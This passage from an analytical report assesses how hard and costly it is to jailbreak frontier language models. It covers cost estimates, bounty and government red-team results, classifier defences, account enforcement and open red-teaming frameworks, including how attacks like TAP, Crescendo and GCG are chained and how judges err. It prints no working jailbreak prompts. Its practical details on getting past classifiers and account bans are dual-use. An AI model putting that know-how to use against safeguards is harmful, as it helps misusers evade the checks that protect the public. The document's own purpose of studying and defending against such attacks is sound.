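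The choice of measure can reverse the order of the domains. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by average spend, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the estimated cost of a first jailbreak it was the most expensive of the four domains where random search found any. This could happen if Grok had many cyber jailbreaks that were mostly alike. The order of the models is much more stable. Timm and colleagues varied the screening, the 75% threshold and the other settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

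### What "over $14,200" means

When a search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues used a statistical bound instead. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, or about one in 333. An attacker who draws candidates the same way should expect to try at least about 333, which FAR.AI prices at $14,200.

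This figure is a lower bound on the average cost, and it applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among these combinations. There may be none, in which case no amount of spending on this method would find one. A lucky attacker could also find one on the first attempt. The bound also depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tested. If it had tested another 9,000 and all had failed, the bound would be about ten times higher, even though the models would be the same.

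The same $14,200 appears in every empty cell, for all four models, although the formula implies it should vary with the price per attempt. Screening also barely changes it. The figure is best treated as the limit of what the test could detect, not as an estimate for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in particular. FAR.AI's headline that the cost of breaking a model varied "more than a hundredfold" compares this limit with an actual estimate for Grok, so the gap is real but nobody has measured its size.

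Nor does the bound cover narrow jailbreaks, such as the one that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5 only weeks before these tests.

### What the prices leave out

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tooling. For attackers without it, they treat the figures as a way to compare difficulty between models, not as a price. The announcement gives the same caveat but adds that some of the successful jailbreaks used blocks that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. However, the team expected copied prompts to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so it rewrote most of its material. How much patching matters depends on the provider, as the unchanged DeepSeek jailbreak in *Security Stress Test* showed.

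An attacker would also have to build a set of test requests and a judge to score the replies. FAR.AI did this using a jailbroken DeepSeek model, several rating models and two specialist companies. Someone who only wants an answer could skip most of this and judge the replies by reading them.

The formula leaves out the risk that the provider will close the attacker's account. At 17.5 tests per candidate, testing 16 candidates on Grok 4.5 takes 280 requests about weapons or hacking, and testing 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro takes nearly 1,000. These are low estimates, because the yields used to calculate them count a candidate as a success if it works in any of five domains. A provider that reviews its customers' use has a good chance of noticing these requests well before the attacker has spent $58.

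Errors by the test's automatic judge make the prices too high. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judge on 600 attempts and found that it wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. At those rates, a candidate would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%, so the search probably overlooked many that a person would have counted. In biology the judge missed a third of the true jailbreaks, so even a perfect candidate would score only about 67% on average. The misses must be unevenly spread, since the expert's set did produce ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the empty biology row in the table is weaker evidence of good defences than it looks. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the reviewers read 100 attempts on each of two earlier models from the same companies, Claude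 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and concluded that none was a true jailbreak.

### Newer models

All four models now have successors or comparable models from the same companies, and a provider's position can change within months. The security company F5 keeps a separate index. Its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reported that Fable 5 entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as in FAR.AI's test. But F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later ranked the newer Grok 4.7 High third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. If that holds up under other tests, SpaceXAI has closed much of the gap, and the $58 price applies to a model that attackers may soon be unable to use.

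Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards of the newest models from Google and OpenAI. Against Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% of attempts succeeded on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's models are still more resistant than Google's, but the difference in success rates is a factor of two to four. These rates can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak, because the successes may be concentrated on the easier requests.

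A ranking by resistance to jailbreaks also leaves out how safeguards affect other users, so a service that refused everything would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines tests of whether refusals hold under common attacks with tests of whether the model still answers harmless questions.

### Whether the answers are any good

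FAR.AI's judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, and the human reviewers asked whether they were detailed enough for a specialist to assess. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of a model's answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to grade bomb recipes. They took harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, for example through an instruction not to discuss biology or by training on refusals. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

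$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

$A_0$ is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions it did not refuse. If accuracy is 90% before refusal training and 45% under the jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it answers through a jailbreak. The tax varied widely among the eight attacks they tested. It was small for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. It reached 92% on mathematics for PAIR and TAP, which use a helper model to rewrite the prompt, although the tests included versions that told the helper to leave the question itself alone. A program could therefore have a high success rate at getting answers even if almost all of them were wrong. The models tested were Llama 3.1 in three sizes and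 Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions, chiefly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost only 7.7%. The gap is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. GCG's suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any model. The strongest attack in the study, an adaptive one that got past Anthropic's classifiers, also reduced accuracy very little.

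The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that jailbreaks can greatly reduce answer quality on weaker models and that some attacks barely reduce it at all. The newer paper also found that the losses shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Anthropic would benefit from the opposite result, so self-interest is unlikely to have biased it toward this one.

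Timm and colleagues overstate the paper slightly when they cite it as showing that the tax disappears in more capable models. Opus 4.6 still lost up to about 25% on the worst of the five question sets, and losses tended to be larger where the questions took more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks. Long technical procedures, like the ones in half of FAR.AI's requests, are probably closer to those tasks than to questions of fact. FAR.AI's jailbreaks also combine several blocks, and Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall further the more text a jailbreak adds. The answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have been noticeably worse than the models' best, though surely not worthless.

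Even the 7.7% may be too low for a beginner. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, such as having the model reason first or criticise its own answer, and kept the one that scored best for each jailbreak and question set. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. The researchers could identify the best one because they had the correct answers, which a novice would not have.

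## Expert hours and account bans at the best-defended services

FAR.AI could not estimate the price of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol from its tests. For services this well defended, the time people have spent trying to break them and the number who succeeded are better evidence.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic screens conversations about weapons with Constitutional Classifiers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the "constitution" is a written list of content to allow and content to block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic turns the list into a working defence in three stages:

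1. Claude writes a large number of example requests and answers for each category on the list.
2. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them and rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It trains one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, adding harmless queries so that they don't block too much.

When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the list and generate fresh examples. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

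The answer classifier judged each answer without seeing the question, and an answer in code words can look innocent on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads both sides of the conversation. They also greatly reduced the computing power the system needs by adding a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a conversation is harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

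The probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it sent about 5.5% of conversations to that classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing required, so the company can leave it on for everyone.

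Getting past classifiers can also make a model's answers less accurate, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two of the attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

### What 3,700 hours of red-teaming found

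Anthropic first tested a prototype, offering prizes of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none of them found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to feed the model parts of one answer.

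The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, who averaged about 11 hours each. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000, or roughly $15 for each of those hours. Most of that work was unpaid, so the total is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions of the classifiers in a bounty program, again with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as having worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it worked on more than five questions, and universal if it worked on all eight.

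| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. That is a good result, but weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and none about a third of the time. The drop in high-risk jailbreaks is a little more convincing. There was one, whereas the old rate would produce an average of 3.7, and one or fewer about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent and the red-teamers as equally good, so the real uncertainty is larger.

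A version with a clean record in the bounty may still be open to a universal jailbreak. The third version also had a clean record, but expert red-teamers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The totals run into thousands of hours because they include everyone who failed. The people who succeeded needed far less time. Those who found the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest version estimated that they had spent 27 hours on average. The universal jailbreak for the second version took 100 hours, and the single high-risk jailbreak for the final version took 30. An unsophisticated misuser is probably more like the 335 people who never finished the public challenge than the four who did.

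### Why government experts need only hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' models to help fix them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Jailbreaking one leading model for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

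This 40-fold difference arose partly because the first model had a publicly known weakness, which the expert found and exploited within the 10 minutes, while the second required a new jailbreak. A novice who came across the same weakness might have broken the first model almost as quickly, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer than the expert's seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the second model.

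The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the subject and the company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the latest models took between about 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the company. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, and AISI found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. A misuser whose request falls outside the few subjects that a company defends heavily may therefore face defences closer to those that Davies's team broke in 10 minutes.

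In its system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI describes a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks that AISI developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration error.

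| Test | Who searched | Time | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge, 2025 | 339 volunteers | About 3,700 hours in total, one success | Detailed answers to all eight chemical weapons questions |
| Final version of the classifiers, 2026 | Bounty participants | 1,736 hours in total, no success | At least half the detail of an unprotected model on all eight questions |
| Two models, 2024–25 | AISI experts | 10 minutes and over 7 hours | A high rate of answers on biological misuse |
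| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI experts | 6 hours | Prohibited answers to every cyber query supplied |

The first two rows add up the time of many people, most of whom failed, whereas the last two give the time of specialists who succeeded. Those specialists look for new attacks for a living, and their hours don't include their years of earlier practice. The fairest comparison with AISI's seven hours is the 27 to 100 hours that successful bounty participants needed, though these figures involve different systems and standards.

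Participants in the public challenge also had help that a misuser would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A misuser would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked, and the company could be fixing the weakness in the meantime.

OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. It spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. At the illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, far more than an unsophisticated misuser could pay to search for jailbreaks OpenAI missed. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The six-hour figure is therefore out of date for OpenAI's newest models, though AISI's methods have presumably improved too.

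### Flags, bans and identity checks

Estimating an attack's cost from the price per query assumes that the provider will keep answering. The GPT-5.5 system card describes how OpenAI may stop answering. One classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model blocks high-risk answers. If an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it automatically, and sometimes a person reviews it too. The review considers the overall potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it.

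Flagging an account can disrupt a search even without a ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A program running on a flagged account would be searching against a stricter model than other customers get, and a beginner might conclude that the code doesn't work.

Suppose a search needs 100,000 queries, the provider flags a third of them, and it closes an account after 100 flags. The search would use up more than 300 accounts. Even if each query cost a tiny fraction of a cent, the user would have to keep finding new accounts, unless they had stolen or resold access. These numbers are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, which it says vary between products. Manual attacks also produce many suspicious messages. Bounty participants made about 114 attempts an hour against the final version of Anthropic's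 classifiers, which would come to about 3,400 in 30 hours.

Usage limits slow a search even if it raises no suspicion. At one query a second, 100,000 queries take 28 hours. Subscription plans can have tighter limits. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let most paying subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they needed credits.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. The researchers withheld some details to limit its spread.

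Identity checks mostly protect special versions of a service. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gives verified defenders and other approved users capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Companies can be much less certain who is using an ordinary customer's account.

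Account enforcement does much less against someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak, but companies that keep conversations can still look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5 for this reason, although it said the requirement had real drawbacks with customers. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool, because security researchers can set off the same flags as criminals.

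### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, US officials learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

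Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and says the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the jailbreak was far more serious than Anthropic said.

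The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, but the public learned of that judgement from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it.

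Anthropic could also truthfully say in June that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but this was less reassuring than it sounded. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's model card, AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. "Universal" refers to how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, so the term does not indicate how many people could use it.

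CNAS proposes to judge this separately, as "diffusion". At the low end, only one sophisticated team can produce the jailbreak. The risk rises when moderately capable groups share the method, when someone publishes the technique, and when someone publishes a prompt that anyone can paste in. Diffusion resembles the discoverability axis of Anthropic's severity scale but also covers people's ability to reproduce an attack they have heard about. Published attack code falls between a technique and a prompt, because the user still has to run it successfully.

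Anthropic's main evidence in the dispute was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. That is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show how easily other people could reproduce the jailbreak. Ease of reproduction is also separate from value, since a very valuable jailbreak may be too difficult for all but a few experts, and a very easy one may be almost worthless. The number of companies that reportedly found the workaround suggests that skilled teams could reproduce it, though they may have shared it with each other. It doesn't show whether beginners could.

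To settle such questions, CNAS wants the US government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants, and try them on other companies' models. That would give officials firmer evidence than a verbal account. But if only government experts run the tests, they will mainly learn what experts can do. Estimating the risk from unsophisticated misusers would also require tests by people without that experience, using only public material and accounts that the provider can ban.

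## Open red-teaming frameworks: what they make easier and what they leave to the user

Attack code released with a paper usually runs one method, while a red-teaming framework runs many against whichever model the user picks, scores the replies and keeps a record. Companies maintain the best-known frameworks and write manuals for them, so someone who cannot get a research repository to work may still be able to run the same attack with a framework.

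### Four frameworks and their intended users

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, to help security professionals and machine learning engineers find risks in their own AI systems. Users can write Python code with it, run ready-made tests from the command line, or work in a browser. Microsoft tells newcomers on the download page that they don't have to be experienced red-teamers to get involved.

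NVIDIA's garak is a command-line scanner for language models. It has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and each sends prompts designed to cause a particular kind of failure. NVIDIA compares garak to nmap and Metasploit, two standard programs for testing the security of computer networks. Many of the probes look for faults that wouldn't help someone misuse a model, such as a tendency to invent facts.

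Promptfoo is for developers who have built a product on a language model. Its plugins generate improper requests, and its strategies then disguise those requests or turn them into longer attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. The user lists the plugins and strategies in a configuration file, along with a description of the product's purpose.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent from the security company Dreadnode that replaces the configuration file. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes a report.

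| Framework | How the user runs it | Examples of attacks | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Browser, command line or Python code | TAP, Crescendo, encodings; GCG separately | Access to the target, and usually to a helper model and a judge |
| garak | Command line | Old handwritten jailbreaks, TAP, encodings, prompt injection | Access to the target, or a computer that can run it |
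| promptfoo | Configuration file or web interface | Templates, Best-of-N, tree search, Crescendo, GCG | Access to the target, a description of it, and a model to write and grade attacks |
| Dreadnode's agent | Typed conversation | More than 45, including TAP and Crescendo | Access to the target, a helper model and a judge |

Crescendo starts a conversation with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Like most attacks in the table, it needs only the target model's text replies. The user therefore needs a GPU only to run a model locally or to use an attack that searches with gradients.

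### Software, connections and combinations

The frameworks help most with software setup. Microsoft offers PyRIT in a container, which bundles everything the program needs, so the user does not have to install Python or resolve package conflicts. *BlackIce* (2025) presents a container with a whole toolkit for AI red-teaming. Research repositories rarely come with anything similar.

The frameworks change quickly. Microsoft warned in *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* that it would remove an older graphical interface in version 0.13.0, and PyRIT has since reached version 1.2.1. The commands in an old tutorial may no longer exist. A programmer would look up the replacements in the manual, but a beginner could easily get stuck.

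Frameworks also make it much easier to connect to the target. Every provider's API has its own format, and an attack written for one needs changes before it will run on another. PyRIT includes connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other services, and can also operate a chatbot through its web page. But the connection gives the user no more access than the provider allows, so if a service returns only text, the framework can't recover token probabilities or weights from it.

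The frameworks also send the prompts, store the conversations and score the replies, and garak keeps a separate log of the attempts it counts as hits. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, the more elaborate attacks stop once they succeed or reach a set token limit. A beginner who wrote such an attack from scratch might forget the limit and run up a large bill.

Packaging may help attackers most by making attacks easier to combine, since ReCode succeeded on GPT-5 by combining older tricks. This used to take a programmer, but a promptfoo user can chain several disguises by listing them in order. Promptfoo rates most simple disguises as raising the number of successful attacks by 20–30%, its ready-made combination of techniques by 60–80%, and most multi-turn attacks by 70–90%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the ranking is plausible.

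### Choosing an attack

Users still have to decide which attacks to use. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) tried four frameworks in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* and found that PyRIT was the most customisable but needed a lot of prompt engineering. PyRIT has since gained packaged test scenarios, which should help, but Dheekonda and colleagues argue that users still need to understand which attacks suit which target and how to combine PyRIT's disguises. Dheekonda helped write PyRIT and so knows it well, but Dreadnode now offers an alternative to it.

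Promptfoo makes choosing strategies easier by recommending a few to start with, but users must write the description of the target themselves. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls this description the most important part of the configuration. Developers testing their own product know who its users are, what data it can reach and what it must never do, but someone misusing the tool to attack somebody else's chatbot has to guess much of this.

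Dreadnode's agent goes furthest in removing the need for skill, and the company's case study is the most direct evidence that a framework can replace programming skill. The agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 goals that ranged from ransomware to a job advertisement biased towards one gender. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

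The headline success rate of 85% is too high. The results list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches a count of 573 "findings", 152 of which are low severity. The other 421 equal the full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the 152 were almost certainly refusals. On the stricter count, the agent needed about 19 attempts per jailbreak.

The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attack prompts and judged the results, so even the 59.5% may be too high. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent cuts weeks of work to hours, but they did not time anyone doing the same work by hand. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The operators in the case study worked for the company that built the agent, and they could presumably recognise a bad result and redirect the agent.

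Llama 4 Scout is also a poor target for measuring how much the agent would help misusers, because its weights are public and there are easier ways around its refusals. The case study doesn't show how well the agent would do against a service with strong classifiers, or how quickly that service would ban its accounts.

### GCG inside a framework

GCG mainly requires model weights and computing power, so it is a good test of how much a framework can make easier. Microsoft keeps it outside PyRIT's core, and the company's *Auxiliary Attacks* describes a separate pipeline that sends the search to Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service. PyRIT can then attach the finished suffix to a request. The pipeline saves the user from writing the search, but the user still needs a cloud account, a suitable GPU to rent and a model with public weights.

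The sample run in the documentation, from December 2025, adds a ready-made suffix to a harmful request, and the target model refuses. The suffix was developed on Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model, but the code specifies only a generic chat connection, so the target may have been a different model. An expert would check that first, but a beginner would see only that the attack failed.

Promptfoo lets users add GCG to a test with one line, but this doesn't make the method more likely to work. The company advises against using GCG for routine testing. It rates the cost as high and the benefit as 0–10%, the lowest range for any of the more elaborate attacks. Promptfoo generates one suffix per request by default, but its example configuration asks for 20. If each suffix independently had the 2% chance of success that the company estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 suffixes would give a 33% chance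 of at least one success.

### Queries, fees and accounts

Frameworks make it easier to send many queries, but they do not reduce the number an attack needs. Promptfoo creates five test requests per plugin by default, and each may turn into many attempts if a strategy branches or retries. By default, a garak scan runs every active probe and asks for five replies to each prompt.

Those defaults suit a company testing its own system. Someone who ran them against a public service would send its provider many well-known jailbreaks, most of them unrelated to the answer they wanted. A more careful user can select a single attack but has to know which one.

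An attack that uses a helper model to rewrite its prompts puts a second account at risk, because the helper model's provider also sees harmful text. Promptfoo warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases, and recommends using OpenAI's models instead. Users without an OpenAI key can have promptfoo's own servers write and grade the attacks. Beginners then don't need to find a helper model that will produce harmful prompts, but another company handles their attacks.

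That company has some control over how people use its software. Promptfoo applies usage limits even to people who run their models locally, and some plugins, including a group for harmful content, work only through its servers. It also records consent for harmful plugins, and its hosted telemetry can include a user's email address, though not the prompts or answers. None of this would stop a programmer, who could modify the open-source code, but it is more of an obstacle to a beginner, especially as Promptfoo describes attacks written by local models as generally low-quality.

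The helper model also affects the quality of the attacks. Promptfoo's manual recommends a "state-of-the-art" helper and gives GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as its example. A user who followed that example in December 2026 would be attacking current models with a much weaker one. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a weaker helper more than halved TAP's success rate, so the choice of helper can matter more than the choice of framework.

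### Wrong verdicts and old attacks

A framework may run thousands of attempts, so the user depends on its judge to find the few that succeeded. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the judges in garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. In the worst case, a garak judge had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language models as judges, were more reliable overall.

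Some of the mistakes were elementary. One scanner counted any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, even one that offered to produce unethical content. PyRIT's judge made a subtler mistake when a reply contained both a refusal and a harmful answer. It identified the harmful answer but scored the whole reply as a refusal because part of it was one.

How safe a model looked therefore depended heavily on the scanner. In the same study, jailbreaks against GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time according to garak, 49% according to CyberSecEval, 9% according to PyRIT and 8% according to Giskard. The scanners used different prompts and different judges, so the figures don't show which scanner was right.

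These were 2024 versions, but a more recent test found similar problems in garak. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and had both garak's usual judges and Grok 4.1 score the same replies. Most of garak's judges look for particular words or patterns. Their verdicts differed from Grok's on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. GPT-5.2 then acted as referee for those 22 categories.

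| Category | Garak's usual judge correct | Grok 4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 21% | 95% |
| "Do Anything Now" and similar handwritten jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Encoded requests | 72% | 74% |
| Plain harmful questions | 74% | 97% |
| TAP | 82% | 75% |
| All 22 categories | 72% | 89% |

The 72% slightly understates garak's overall accuracy, because it leaves out the three categories on which the judges nearly always agreed. The referee was also a language model and may share some of Grok's mistakes, although it agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies. But these limitations can't explain the poor result for malware, where garak's usual verdicts were wrong more often than right.

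Better judging adds little to the cost of a scan. The target's replies cost about $15 per scan, and having Grok judge all of them added $5.25. Replacing only the worst few judges raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents. But the user has to know that the verdicts are unreliable and which judges to replace, and the scan's report doesn't include either.

Wrong verdicts probably hurt defenders more than misusers. A company wants to know how often its system fails, and a judge that makes many errors gives it the wrong rate. A misuser needs only one answer and can usually recognise a refusal by reading it. A wrong answer that looks right is a greater danger to the misuser. These judges check whether an attack succeeded, and the studies of their accuracy did not test whether the chemistry or code in an answer was correct. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, TAP, which comes with PyRIT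 and garak and has a close equivalent in promptfoo, had one of the highest "jailbreak taxes", meaning the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. The frameworks can't measure that loss in the answers a user gets.

The attacks in these frameworks also become outdated. Promptfoo describes fixed disguises as easy to detect and often patched, and garak's download page still demonstrates a handwritten jailbreak on GPT-2, a 2019 model with no refusal training. Maintainers can add newer attacks, but providers can download the same package and train against it. Much of the older material is also available without a framework. For example, one promptfoo plugin draws on a public collection by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, that anyone can copy by hand.

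### Evidence from people who automate

The largest dataset on how people attack language models with and without automation comes from Crucible, a free site where Dreadnode sets security puzzles. In most of them, the player tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of these puzzles. Players who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

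That 22-point gap doesn't show how much automation would help a beginner, because players chose whether to automate, and those who could write a script were probably better at the puzzles anyway. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who had used automation, mainly from the number and timing of requests. Their method would tend to label very persistent players as automated, so some of the gap may reflect persistence.

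The gap in success rates between automated and manual sessions is small given the difference in effort. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and one of 472 almost always. But attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each reply, and harder puzzles attract more automation. Manual players who succeeded also tended to do so faster, partly because people rarely write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in two minutes.

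Crucible made automation easy with example code and an interface for programs, but players automated only 347 of roughly 6,600 attempts at a whole puzzle, or 5.2%. Many visitors were only trying the site out, with a median of 18 messages each, but the low rate still suggests that most people don't use attack code just because it is available. About 41% of players never solved a puzzle, even though the site invited attacks and reported each success.

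Mulla and colleagues did not identify which software the players used, so the results can't be credited to PyRIT, garak or any other framework. To measure how much a framework helps beginners, researchers would have to recruit some, give them all the same goals and accounts, and let a randomly chosen half use the framework. Neither the Crucible study nor the tests of scanners did this, and Dheekonda and colleagues report no trial with beginners. The claim that frameworks let beginners carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't is therefore inferred from what the software does.

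### Defensive value and the risk of misuse

These frameworks are useful to small firms, many of which now build products on language models without employing anyone who knows how to attack them. The stated aim of NVIDIA's *garak* is to "lift the LLM security poverty line", and a scan with a better judge costs only roughly $20. A firm can repeat the same tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions. Promptfoo can also add previously successful attacks to later tests, so that developers notice if an old weakness returns.

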